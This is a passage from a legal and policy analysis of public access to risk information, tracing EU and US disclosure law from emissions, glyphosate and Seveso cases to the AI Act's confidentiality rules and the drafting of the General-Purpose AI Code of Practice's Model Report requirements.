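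The Court's press release on the two judgments stressed that companies could not use confidentiality to block information on emissions, while *EU court upholds keeping business info confidential*, in the trade publication Feedstuffs, presented them as a victory for business. Both accounts are partly right, since the judges refused to limit the disclosure rule to emissions from factories but also refused to apply it to everything in the file.

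### The glyphosate studies and the food safety authority

The rule faced a harder test in 2019, over studies of whether glyphosate causes cancer. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which reviews the science for the EU's decisions on pesticides, concluded that it was unlikely to be carcinogenic. EFSA attributed the difference partly to studies that the cancer agency had not assessed. Manufacturers owned those studies, and outside scientists could not read them.

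Four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the studies. Their request could have covered about 1,500 studies, so they narrowed it to the evidence on cancer, which left 75 unpublished studies. EFSA released the raw data and the findings in tables and figures, but withheld the sections on methods and experimental conditions and the discussion of the results. It argued that scientists could check its work using the released material, and that full disclosure might seriously harm companies that had invested heavily in the research. The members sued over the 12 studies they considered most important.

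EFSA's best argument came from the *Bayer* judgment. Laboratory staff had fed rats and mice far more glyphosate than any person would encounter in normal use. If tests at excessive doses fall outside the emissions rule, these studies seemed to fall outside it too.

In *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), the General Court accepted the facts about the doses but rejected the conclusion that the studies had nothing to do with ordinary human exposure. The studies were meant to discover whether glyphosate, which people already encounter as residues in food and water, could give them cancer, and EFSA had relied on the results to judge ordinary exposure. The court observed that if the studies were unrelated to such exposure, EFSA would have cleared glyphosate on purely hypothetical data.

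This is a fine distinction, because the *Bayer* judgment did exclude data from tests at doses well above the permitted maximum. The two can be reconciled by separating studies of overdoses from studies that use high doses to learn about normal exposure. Toxicologists routinely do the second kind, since a small group of animals may show no effect at realistic doses. If the dose alone decided the matter, a company could keep most cancer studies secret, although they are among the studies people have most reason to read.

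Once the emissions rule applied, the law presumed an overriding public interest in disclosure, so EFSA could not rely on the companies' commercial interests. The General Court also considered it irrelevant whether the published material was already sufficient for scrutiny. It annulled EFSA's refusal to release the withheld sections.

The General Court decided a similar case, *Tweedale*, on the same day. Burchi (2019), in *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information*, describes it as a dispute over two toxicity studies that were central to setting glyphosate's acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day over a lifetime without appreciable risk. The European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General Court* (2019) records that EFSA lost both cases.

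Even a fairly detailed summary containing raw data had not been enough. Someone who has the results of an experiment but not the methods can repeat the calculations, but cannot easily tell whether the experiment was well designed and carried out.

### Audits and investigations

The emissions rule does not cover every document about the environment, and documents outside it are much harder to obtain. ClientEarth discovered this when it asked the Commission in July 2020 for documents on how Denmark and France enforced EU fishing rules. By the time the case reached court, twelve documents were in dispute: eleven final audit reports and a follow-up to an action plan. ClientEarth wanted them because lawmakers were revising the regulation on fisheries control, and it needed to know where the existing controls failed to be able to suggest improvements.

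ClientEarth's case against the Commission involved no trade secrets. The Commission relied on the exception for inspections, investigations and audits. The General Court accepted that a general presumption of non-disclosure could cover such documents, so the Commission did not have to justify secrecy for each one. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2024) dismissed ClientEarth's appeal in case C-249/23 P on 5 September 2024. The judges pointed out that the Aarhus Regulation excludes investigations from the emissions rule, especially those into possible breaches of EU law. Early publicity might make it harder for the Commission to negotiate with a government and end a breach without going to court.

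ClientEarth therefore had to prove an overriding public interest itself. The judges accepted that it might need the reports to take part effectively in the revision, but found this argument too general. Anyone interested in an environmental law could say the same about any relevant document, and the exception would then protect nothing. Uncomfortably, the more a document would inform public debate in general, the less that seems to help the requester, unless they can point to something specific about their case.

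When no presumption applies, the institution must show how disclosure could specifically and actually damage the protected interest, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical, as the General Court (2026) restated in a later ClientEarth case. The institution does not have to prove that harm will follow, but it must give tangible reasons for expecting it.

Court victories also do not guarantee that the public can find the data. Hafen (2025), writing for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental organisations, criticises the EU's online portal on industrial emissions, which is supposed to show what about 60,000 installations release. According to Hafen, the portal refers to an exception for confidential business information that may keep some data off it, but does not specify what the exception includes. Hafen also says the portal does not directly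 integrate permit conditions or inspection findings. The Bureau campaigns for more disclosure, so it has an interest in finding gaps. But companies have their weakest claim to secrecy over emissions, and an unexplained exception makes it hard to check whether the authorities are applying the rule.

### Safety reports for major-accident sites

Pesticide companies mainly worried about competitors, but authorities responsible for sites that store large amounts of chlorine or explosives also have to consider attackers. The EU's rules for such sites are named after Seveso, an Italian town contaminated by dioxin from a chemical plant in 1976. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, divides sites into two tiers according to the quantities of dangerous substances they hold. The upper tier faces stricter requirements, according to the European Commission.

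The operator of an upper-tier site must write a safety report for the authority. The report identifies the major accidents that could happen, describes how far their effects might reach, and must demonstrate that the operator has taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit the damage. The same information could help someone who wants to cause an accident.

Article 14 of the directive, *Information to the public*, sets different rules for different kinds of information. Some must be permanently available, including online, such as what the site does, which dangerous substances it holds and how the authorities would warn people in an emergency. For upper-tier sites, this includes a summary of the main accident scenarios. People who live close enough to be harmed by an accident must also regularly receive clear instructions on what to do, without having to ask. Anyone can get the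 safety report itself on request.

The operator may ask for parts of the report to stay confidential, but under Article 22, *Access to information and confidentiality*, the authority decides whether to withhold them. It may do so only on the grounds in Directive 2003/4, which include public security and commercial confidentiality. The authority may also withhold passages on its own initiative, on the same grounds.

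If the authority agrees to withhold something, the public gets an amended report, which may be a non-technical summary. It must include at least general information on major-accident hazards and their potential effects on people and the environment. In a hypothetical case, the authority might remove the position of a shut-off valve and the guards' timetable but leave in a map of the streets that a chlorine cloud could reach. Residents could see that their school is within reach of the cloud, but they could not assess whether the valve would close in time.

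Article 14's minimum requirements for an amended report are weak, because an authority might satisfy their wording by accepting a four-page summary in place of a 300-page report. The better reading is that the authority would also have to explain why it could not release more, since Directive 2003/4 contains both the grounds for withholding information and the duty to separate what is secret from what is not. In *Križan* the Court of Justice enforced that duty against an authority that had withheld a whole document.

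The emissions rule may be of limited help with accident scenarios. In *Bayer*, the court confined it to releases that are foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use, and a burst tank is not in normal use. An operator could then claim commercial confidentiality for an accident scenario but not for the daily discharge from the same tank.

Under Article 15, the public concerned must have an early opportunity to comment on plans for a new site, on significant changes to an existing one, and on new developments nearby, such as housing, that could increase the risk or the consequences of an accident. After deciding, the authority must publish its reasons and explain how it took the comments into account. The article does not make this right to comment depend on how much of the safety report people have seen, so someone who has read only the amended version may still object to a school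 next to the site.

### American reading rooms

The United States faced the same problem in 1999 and chose to restrict how people could read the information. Under the Clean Air Act, about 15,000 sites had to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by June of that year. Each plan included an off-site consequence analysis, which estimated how far a toxic cloud or an explosion would reach in the worst case and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA had intended to post the plans online. The FBI and the chemical industry warned that a searchable national database of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets.

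Congress responded in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act exempted the worst-case analyses from the ordinary freedom of information law. Before writing permanent rules, the government had to assess how much internet publication would increase the risk of terrorism and how far disclosure encouraged companies to make their sites safer.

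The EPA and the Department of Justice issued the rules in August 2000. The rules provided for at least 50 reading rooms across the country, where anyone could see paper copies of the analyses after showing identification and signing in. Visitors could take notes but could not photocopy or remove them. Each person could read the analyses for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country, plus those for sites that might affect the area where they lived or worked.

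The rest of each plan stayed public, including its description of the site's recent accidents and prevention programme. The EPA took the plans off its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but people could still request the unrestricted parts. The Act also made companies hold a public meeting to discuss their plans and summarise the worst case, although small businesses could post a notice instead. Officials who deliberately leaked the restricted analyses faced criminal penalties.

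A visitor to an American reading room sees the actual analysis, whereas someone who asks for a Seveso safety report may get a version with the sensitive parts removed. But the American rules took away the ability to copy and compare analyses. That may be a tolerable loss for a family living next to a chlorine plant, who mostly care about one site, but it is a serious one for anyone looking for patterns, because reading the analyses for 1,000 distant sites at ten a month would take more than eight years. Congress foresaw part of this problem and told the EPA to create a separate route for qualified researchers, including those working for industry or public interest groups, on condition that they did not pass the analyses on.

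The EU and the United States also differ in who decides what to restrict. In the EU, an authority considers each safety report and the operator's reasons for withholding passages from it. In the United States, Congress and two government departments made one decision for a whole category of information. The US approach is cheaper and more predictable, and it leaves companies little room to exaggerate their need for secrecy, but it restricts harmless and dangerous analyses alike.

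### Terrorism risk in nuclear licensing

American courts have dealt with a more extreme claim, that a risk is too sensitive to include in an environmental assessment at all. The National Environmental Policy Act, the model for much of the world's EIA law, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), opponents of a Navy weapons store wanted an environmental statement on the nuclear weapons they believed it would hold. The Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish anything that would reveal whether the weapons were there. But it said that an agency may have to study environmental effects internally even if the public can never read the result.

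That distinction mattered at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station on the Californian coast. In December 2001 its owner applied for a licence to store spent fuel on the site. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on the storage facility. The NRC refused in January 2003 and gave four reasons: an attack was too remote from the licensing decision, its probability could not be calculated, the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and a public procedure was the wrong place for sensitive security matters.

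In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found none of the NRC's four reasons for not doing the study sufficient. It thought the first was hard to reconcile with the NRC's efforts to protect nuclear plants from terrorist attacks. On secrecy, it followed *Weinberger* and held that the NRC might have to keep some information from the public but still had to do the study. Secrecy also did not explain why the NRC refused to hear from local people, who could submit what they knew about the site, the roads or the population even if they never learned what the NRC concluded from it.

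In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), the Third Circuit disagreed with the Ninth Circuit about the underlying duty. It held that the NRC did not have to study terrorism at the Oyster Creek plant when considering a new licence, because an attack would be the act of a third party and too loosely connected to the licence for the environmental statute to cover it. The NRC's duty therefore depends on which part of the country a plant is in. The Third Circuit did not base its ruling on secrecy, so it did not contradict what the Ninth Circuit said on that subject.

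NRC staff studied the risk of an attack at Diablo Canyon and in 2007 published a supplement to the environmental assessment, which concluded that an attack was unlikely to have significant environmental effects. The NRC kept the sensitive details of the attack scenarios secret. Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could see the protected material under safeguards and dispute the conclusion. The NRC refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2011. The group had won the right to have the NRC consider the risk and to submit information about it, but it could not examine all the evidence the NRC had relied on.

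## The AI Act makes model documentation confidential, 2021 to 2024

Anyone may request a chemical site's safety report under the Seveso rules, and the authority needs a specific ground to withhold part of it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, whatever the Commission obtains from a provider of a general-purpose model falls under a duty of confidentiality, and a few separate provisions require publication. Lawmakers had drafted most of that duty before they had any rules for such models. In 2023, the European Parliament voted for a considerably more open arrangement.

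### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 to regulate AI systems according to their use. Software for sorting job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk, so its provider would have had to document it for the authorities and enter it in a public EU database. Article 70 of the proposal required national authorities, and the bodies that certify products, to keep what they learned confidential. The proposal had no separate category for models that can do many different things, so nobody was yet deciding whether the public should see such a model's safety case.

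Some legal scholars objected that the proposal favoured secrecy over transparency, and suggested access on request, as in the pharmaceutical sector. In November 2021 European Digital Rights and more than 100 other civil society organisations asked for a right to complain and a fuller public database that would also show who was using high-risk systems. They were mainly concerned with systems that affect individuals directly, such as software that flags people for welfare fraud.

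National governments agreed their position in the Council in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their text mentioned general-purpose AI but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk rules would apply to it. In May 2023, Parliament's committees proposed specific duties for providers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called this perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts. The full Parliament adopted its amendments in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

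The European Parliament's amendments would have required every provider of a foundation model to register it in the EU database. The entry would have had to describe the foreseeable risks, the measures against them, and the results of internal and external testing. It would also have had to describe the risks that remained and explain why the provider could not mitigate them. A provider might have covered all this in a page or two, but the entry would have dealt with much the same subjects as a Model Report.

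| Information about a model | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Public database | Published list, only for models with systemic risk |
| Data sources | Public database | Published summary of training content |
| Capabilities and limitations | Public database | Authorities, and companies that build on the model |
| Risks, countermeasures and remaining risks | Public database | Commission, for models with systemic risk |
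| Computing power and training time | Public database | Authorities, on request |
| Test results | Public database | Authorities, on request |

Providers were to keep the technical documentation itself at the authorities' disposal for ten years, and Parliament did not propose publishing it or consulting the public before a model went on sale. Parliament came closer to consultation for high-risk systems. Most organisations planning to use one would have had to assess its effects on fundamental rights, involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, and give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. Article 27 of the final Act still requires an assessment from public bodies and some companies but drops the six-week response period.

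Industry objected to the foundation-model rules mostly for reasons other than publication. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, criticised the rules in an open letter, chiefly over compliance costs and liability. The dispute over publication was about training data, which Reuters' *EU's AI Act sparks debate over transparency in data use* (2024) called one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets.

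In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and suggested codes of conduct instead. They still wanted developers to produce a "model card" for each model, a short document describing its capabilities and limits. The following month Parliament and the Council reached a deal that kept binding duties for models but left models out of the public database. They negotiated in private, and the positions they had published beforehand do not show who gave up the database entry or why.

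### Article 78 on confidentiality

The final rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, binds more people than the 2021 version did. It covers the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products, and any other person "involved in the application of this Regulation", so outside experts hired by the AI Office must also keep information confidential. Providers may still publish as much as they like about their own models.

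Those bound by Article 78 must handle information in a way that protects, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- information classified under EU or national law

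Only the first item belongs to the provider, so a company's consent might not be enough for publication. The Commission could withhold a report during an investigation even if the company did not object to its release. The mention of source code probably matters less for a Model Report than for other files, because a provider can describe its tests and safeguards without quoting much code.

The protection of trade secrets does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, which include exercising freedom of expression and exposing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Margoni and King (2026) stress that Article 78 is therefore subject to the directive's rules on lawful disclosure and the public interest. This is true, but Article 5 provides a defence, not a right of access. It protects a journalist or whistleblower whom a company sues for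 disclosing a secret, but does not entitle anyone to obtain a document.

A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies because regulators may disclose only what is "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access just by asserting confidentiality. In the adopted text, however, "strictly necessary" limits the data that authorities may request, not what they may release. The second point is stronger, since Article 78 contains no test for a company's claim of secrecy and no procedure for examining it. In the Pezinok landfill case, the inspectorate wrongly accepted a company's confidentiality label, and an official who relied on Article 78 alone could easily make the same mistake.

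Authorities must also protect the data they collect against cyberattacks and, in accordance with applicable law, delete them once they no longer need them for their original purpose. Deletion makes sense for a file that a hostile government might want to steal. But someone can get a chemical plant's monitoring data five years after they were collected only because the authority still has them, and by the time someone makes the same request about an AI model, the authority might have deleted the data.

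Article 78 does allow the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Officials in other countries might therefore read documents that are withheld from the European public.

Two further provisions apply this general rule to models. Article 53(7) covers the documentation that all providers of general-purpose models must keep, including the results of their evaluations. Article 55(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers what the Commission obtains about systemic risks, serious incidents and cybersecurity. Both apply to "any information or documentation" obtained under the article, "including trade secrets", so the duty covers test results that would be worthless to a competitor as well as the training method.

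Neither provision has an equivalent of the emissions rule or of the GMO amendment's ban on secret risk assessments. Under the AI Act, a company can claim confidentiality for any part of a model's safety documentation.

The Act is less clear about what happens when somebody asks the Commission for a document. Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and for the Commission, Union law includes the access-to-documents regulation. On one reading, Article 78 governs how officials handle files day to day, and the Commission must still apply the ordinary exceptions to a public request and release whatever is not sensitive. On the other, Parliament and the Council meant to keep the whole class of documents closed, or at least gave the Commission grounds for a general presumption of non-disclosure.

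The Act does not explicitly settle the question, but the wording of Article 78 fits the first reading better. The article does not mention or suspend the access-to-documents regulation. The preamble to the Trade Secrets Directive also lists that regulation and the Aarhus Regulation among the rules that the directive leaves intact. Supporters of the second reading can point to the breadth of Articles 53(7) and 55(3), and to the protection of investigations and audits, which resembles the exception under which ClientEarth lost the fisheries case.

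The stated reason for confidentiality, in Recital 167 of the AI Act, is to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities at national and EU level. This explains why a French regulator should be able to send a file to Brussels without worrying about leaks, but it does not address whether people who may be harmed by a model should be able to read about its risks.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended dozens of the Act's provisions but left Articles 53, 55 and 78 unchanged.

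### What the Act makes public

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it, following a template from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts some open-source models from the documentation duties but not from this one. Parliament had asked for a narrower summary, covering only generative AI and copyrighted training data, but copyright remained a main purpose of the broader version. Margoni and King quote the Act's preamble, which says the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights. A novelist might learn from it that a provider used a collection containing her books. The summary does not have to cover whether the model can help someone attack a computer network.

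The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that its model will meet it. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The article does not require the Commission to publish these arguments or its reply, so an outsider may see that a model is missing from the list without learning why. The protection of trade secrets can also limit what the list contains, which might matter if a company has notified the Commission of a model it has not yet announced.

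The final Act kept the EU database, but only for AI systems. Under Articles 49 and 71, providers of many high-risk systems must register them, and most entries are public. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems classed by their use, such as recruitment software, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices. The database will therefore probably contain little about high-risk systems for some time.

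The same amendments reduced what providers must disclose in the database when they claim an exemption. A provider whose system is used in a high-risk area, such as recruitment, may conclude that the system itself poses no significant risk. It must still register the system, and the 2024 text also required it to summarise its reasons in the database. Since July 2026 it only has to name the exemption it relies on. The provider keeps the full assessment, which authorities can request. The preamble to the amendments describes this registration as "crucial" for public accountability, but an outsider would need the reasons to judge whether the provider was right.

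The 2026 amendments improved public access to information in one respect. The AI Office now supervises many systems built on a provider's own model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained the model behind it. When the Office finds that such a system breaks the Act, or accepts binding commitments from the company, it must publish the main content of its decision and the names of the parties. The amendments did not add a corresponding duty for decisions about models.

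The Act therefore does not require anyone to publish an account of a model's risks. The Code of Practice added a conditional public summary in 2025.

### Energy use

The Act also briefly addresses AI's energy consumption. In 2023 Parliament wanted providers to design foundation models so that their energy consumption could be measured and logged. Under Annex XI of the final Act, providers must instead record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in the technical documentation. The Commission may adopt measurement methods to make the figures comparable and verifiable. The figures are meant for the authorities, and providers do not have to include them in the public summary of training content.

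Providers give this documentation to the AI Office "upon request". If the AI Office never asks for the energy figures, a citizen may have nothing to request from the Commission, because the Aarhus right of access covers only what an authority holds.

If the AI Office obtains the figures, it will have to reconcile Article 53(7) with the Aarhus Regulation. Even if the figures count as environmental information, the emissions rule may not apply, because electricity use is not itself an emission. The resulting emissions depend on where and when the company ran its computers, and the Court of Justice refused in the glyphosate case to extend the rule to everything connected with emissions. If the rule does not apply, the Commission could still weigh the company's commercial interests against disclosure.

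### Who besides the provider has a role

Much of the supervision of models takes place in conversations between the AI Office and providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first tool, with formal powers in reserve. The Act gives some outsiders a role in supervision, but most of them qualify through their expertise or their business relationship with the provider.

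The scientific panel, a group of independent experts selected by the Commission, has the most influence. It can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a risk at EU level, and the Commission may then designate it as a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the panel can also ask the Commission to request documents from a provider if the panel's work requires them, but the Commission does not have to agree.

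Even then, the panel's rules let only the expert leading the work, called the rapporteur, and the contributors see the documents, and only for a limited time. The rules, reproduced in Springflod's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information*, require the rapporteur first to promise to use the documents only for the stated purpose and to describe how the experts will keep them confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. The American reading rooms had some similar precautions, but any member of the public with identification could enter one.

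Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, receive documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations. They can also complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission asks complainants to identify themselves, explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

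No one else has a formal procedure for complaining about the model itself. Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organisation complain about a suspected infringement to the authority that supervises AI systems. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has been able to use its powers after such a complaint about a system it supervises. A consumer association could therefore complain about a chatbot. If its real objection were that the company had tested the underlying model badly for systemic risks, it could write to the AI Office but not file a formal complaint.

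National authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have better access than associations do, because they can obtain documentation when they need it for their work. The 2026 amendments route these requests through the market surveillance authorities. This route probably does not give an equality body access to a Model Report, because only the Commission supervises models. Civil society also has seats on the Act's advisory forum, alongside industry and academia, but the forum advises the Commission on general questions and does not have to see or approve the documentation for a particular model.

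None of these procedures gives residents, users or associations a right to comment before a provider releases a model, even if the model could affect far more people than a chemical plant.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, came somewhat closer to requiring public involvement. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU signed it the same day. Under Article 19, countries must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI systems are duly considered through "public discussion and multistakeholder consultation", as appropriate. Another article, on managing risks, calls for considering the views of people whose rights a system may affect, where appropriate.

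Article 19 resembles the Aarhus Convention's weak provisions on general rules much more than its provisions on individual projects. It does not require a minimum consultation period, the release of documents or an explanation of how the public's comments affected a decision. It also covers important questions about AI rather than individual model releases. A government that organised a national debate on AI in schools could fairly claim to have complied, even if it never asked the public about a particular model.

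## The Code of Practice and its conditional public summary, 2024 to 2025

The public has no say in the release of an individual model, but people outside the industry helped shape the Code of Practice, under which signatories report on a model's risks. Drafting lasted from September 2024 to July 2025. At first the drafters wanted companies to publish their Model Reports with some redactions. The final text requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

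### Who took part in the drafting

The AI Office launched the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with a plenary meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Four working groups dealt with transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office chaired the groups and wrote the text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the technical safeguards group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the governance group, which covered publication.

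The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs also met national governments and members of the European Parliament, and ran separate workshops for providers, including one on 23 October 2024, about three weeks before the first draft came out.

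Anyone could read the drafts, but the chairs invited written comments on the second and third only from working-group participants and observers of the plenary. People commenting on the first draft had two weeks, from 14 to 28 November 2024, less than half the minimum consultation period for an EIA report.

The chairs did act like a permitting authority in one respect, explaining in notes to the second and third drafts what they had changed and why. These notes show that providers did not get their way on every point. The second draft let companies discard records of serious incidents after 12 months. Stakeholders found this too short, so the chairs extended the period to 36 months in the third draft, and it became five years in the final text.

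Critics still thought providers had too much access. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil society organisations recalled long-standing criticism that industry had heavily influenced the Code. They cited *Coded for privileged access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. According to the copy of the letter published by EDRi, the observatory had also complained to the European Ombudsman about a conflict of interest involving the AI Office.

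The dispute sharpened over the final text because the chairs published no further draft for comment after March 2025. CAIDP, an American policy group, reports in *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* that the Commission scheduled workshops for 2 and 3 July to present the finished Code to AI companies. A cross-party group of members of the European Parliament then asked in a letter why the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes when most providers had reportedly received the full text. Andrews quotes the letter in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

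In its public statements, the European Commission stresses how many people took part. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits more than 1,000 stakeholders, including academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations. The Commission also planned workshops for civil society when it announced the third draft. Neither the number of participants nor the planned workshops explain why providers might have seen the final text before Parliament did.

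Some of the imbalance comes from the AI Act itself. Under Article 56(3), the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations and academics "may support the process". There is also a practical reason to give providers a larger role, since a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it. But this gives them leverage over any measure they dislike, including publication.

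### Four versions of the publication measure

In the European Commission's first draft, signatories committed to publishing the whole model report, then called a Safety and Security Report. They could redact passages if publishing them would substantially increase systemic risk, and sensitive commercial information only if publishing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company would have had to weigh even a genuine trade secret against the public benefit of publishing it, as national authorities must do under Directive 2003/4.

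The chairs asked participants how burdensome it would be to publish the reports, given that many companies already published model cards. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs record that providers said publication was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In response, the chairs accepted model cards or similar documents as substitutes. They also presented the redaction of commercial information as a concession, although the first draft had already allowed it in almost the same words.

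The third draft made publication conditional. Signatories would publish information only where "necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks". The chairs acknowledged that publication was already common practice in the industry, but wanted to bring the measure closer to the Act. They still listed public awareness and society's resilience among the purposes of publication. A company that published a summary instead of the full report would have had to describe its testing methods and summarise its reasons for releasing the model.

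Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final safety chapter of July 2025, omits those purposes, the methods and the reasons for release. It also omits the test that weighed commercial secrecy against the benefit to society.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
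| What signatories publish | The report, with redactions | The report, with redactions, or a model card or similar document | The report, with redactions, or a document summarising it | A summary, with redactions |
| When they have to publish | Always | Always; suggested deadline of five days after release | Where necessary to enable assessment and mitigation of risks | Where necessary to assess or mitigate risks, with an exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models |
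| When they may redact commercial information | If the harm is disproportionate to the benefit to society | Same | Same | When it is sensitive |
| When the AI Office gets the full report | Before the decision it concerns | By market placement, ideally two weeks earlier | By market placement | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later |

The last row shows the same trend. Providers had worried that sending the report in advance might suggest they needed approval, so in the second draft the chairs moved the deadline to the day the model is placed on the market.

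The chairs' own notes therefore trace the first cuts to providers. For the third draft, the chairs gave only a legal reason, alignment with the Act, but providers had already made that argument. The final chapter has no explanatory notes, so it is harder to say who asked for the last changes, but industry was certainly still pressing for less. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects to provisions "beyond AI Act requirements".

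Others pushed for more transparency. CAIDP reports that on 25 June 2025 a group including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton wrote to the Commission's president, warning that major providers had drastically reduced their transparency about new models. In early July a Commission presentation alarmed civil society groups, and the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* called on the Commission to "bring back public transparency". According to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), a coalition argued that publishing risk documentation was fully in line with the Act.

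*AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that members of the European Parliament complained on 9 July about the "last-minute removal" of public transparency. The text published the next day kept a weaker publication measure, so "removal" is too strong a word for that version. Two of the members who had complained, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, welcomed the finished Code and urged all providers to sign it, according to *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (CADE, 2025).

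The legal argument for the condition has some merit. The Code exists to help companies comply with the Act, which does not itself require such publication. Publication falls under Article 55 only if it counts as a way of assessing or mitigating risk, and the condition closely follows that wording. But the argument does not explain the later cuts. Once publication is necessary to reduce a risk, nothing in Article 55 suggests that a company's commercial interests should prevail without being weighed against that need. Article 78 does not prevent companies from publishing either.

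### What a Model Report contains

Five measures in the final chapter specify the contents of the full report. Under Measure 7.1, the provider describes the model's architecture in broad terms, its training method and data, what it can do, and how people use it. The provider also explains how it intends the model to behave, including which topics the model should refuse. It has to supply the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

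Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for proceeding. The provider must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has left for uncertainties such as errors in its tests. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. For example, a provider might consider its model safe because criminals would still need expert help to use it for a major cyberattack. It would then have to acknowledge that the justification would fail if amateurs learned to do this without expert help. Providers must also describe how they decided to proceed, including whether governments or outside evaluators influenced the decision.

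Providers largely decide for themselves what level of risk is "acceptable". Measure 4.1 requires them to define risk tiers, based at least on what a model can do, and to explain why their use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The AI Office can dispute the explanation, but the Code does not set a common limit comparable to a legal limit on wastewater.

Measure 7.3, by far the longest of the five, covers the evidence. Every signatory must analyse four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks. They report their estimates of each risk and all the test results that matter for understanding them.

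If testers asked the model to break into a simulated hospital network, for example, the report would have to explain how they ran and scored the test and, where possible, how the model compared with people. The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so it cannot choose only the ones that look best. The AI Office may request more samples.

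The provider must also describe all its safeguards and their limitations. It states which kinds of attacker it wants to keep out and how it stops them from stealing the model. It then outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

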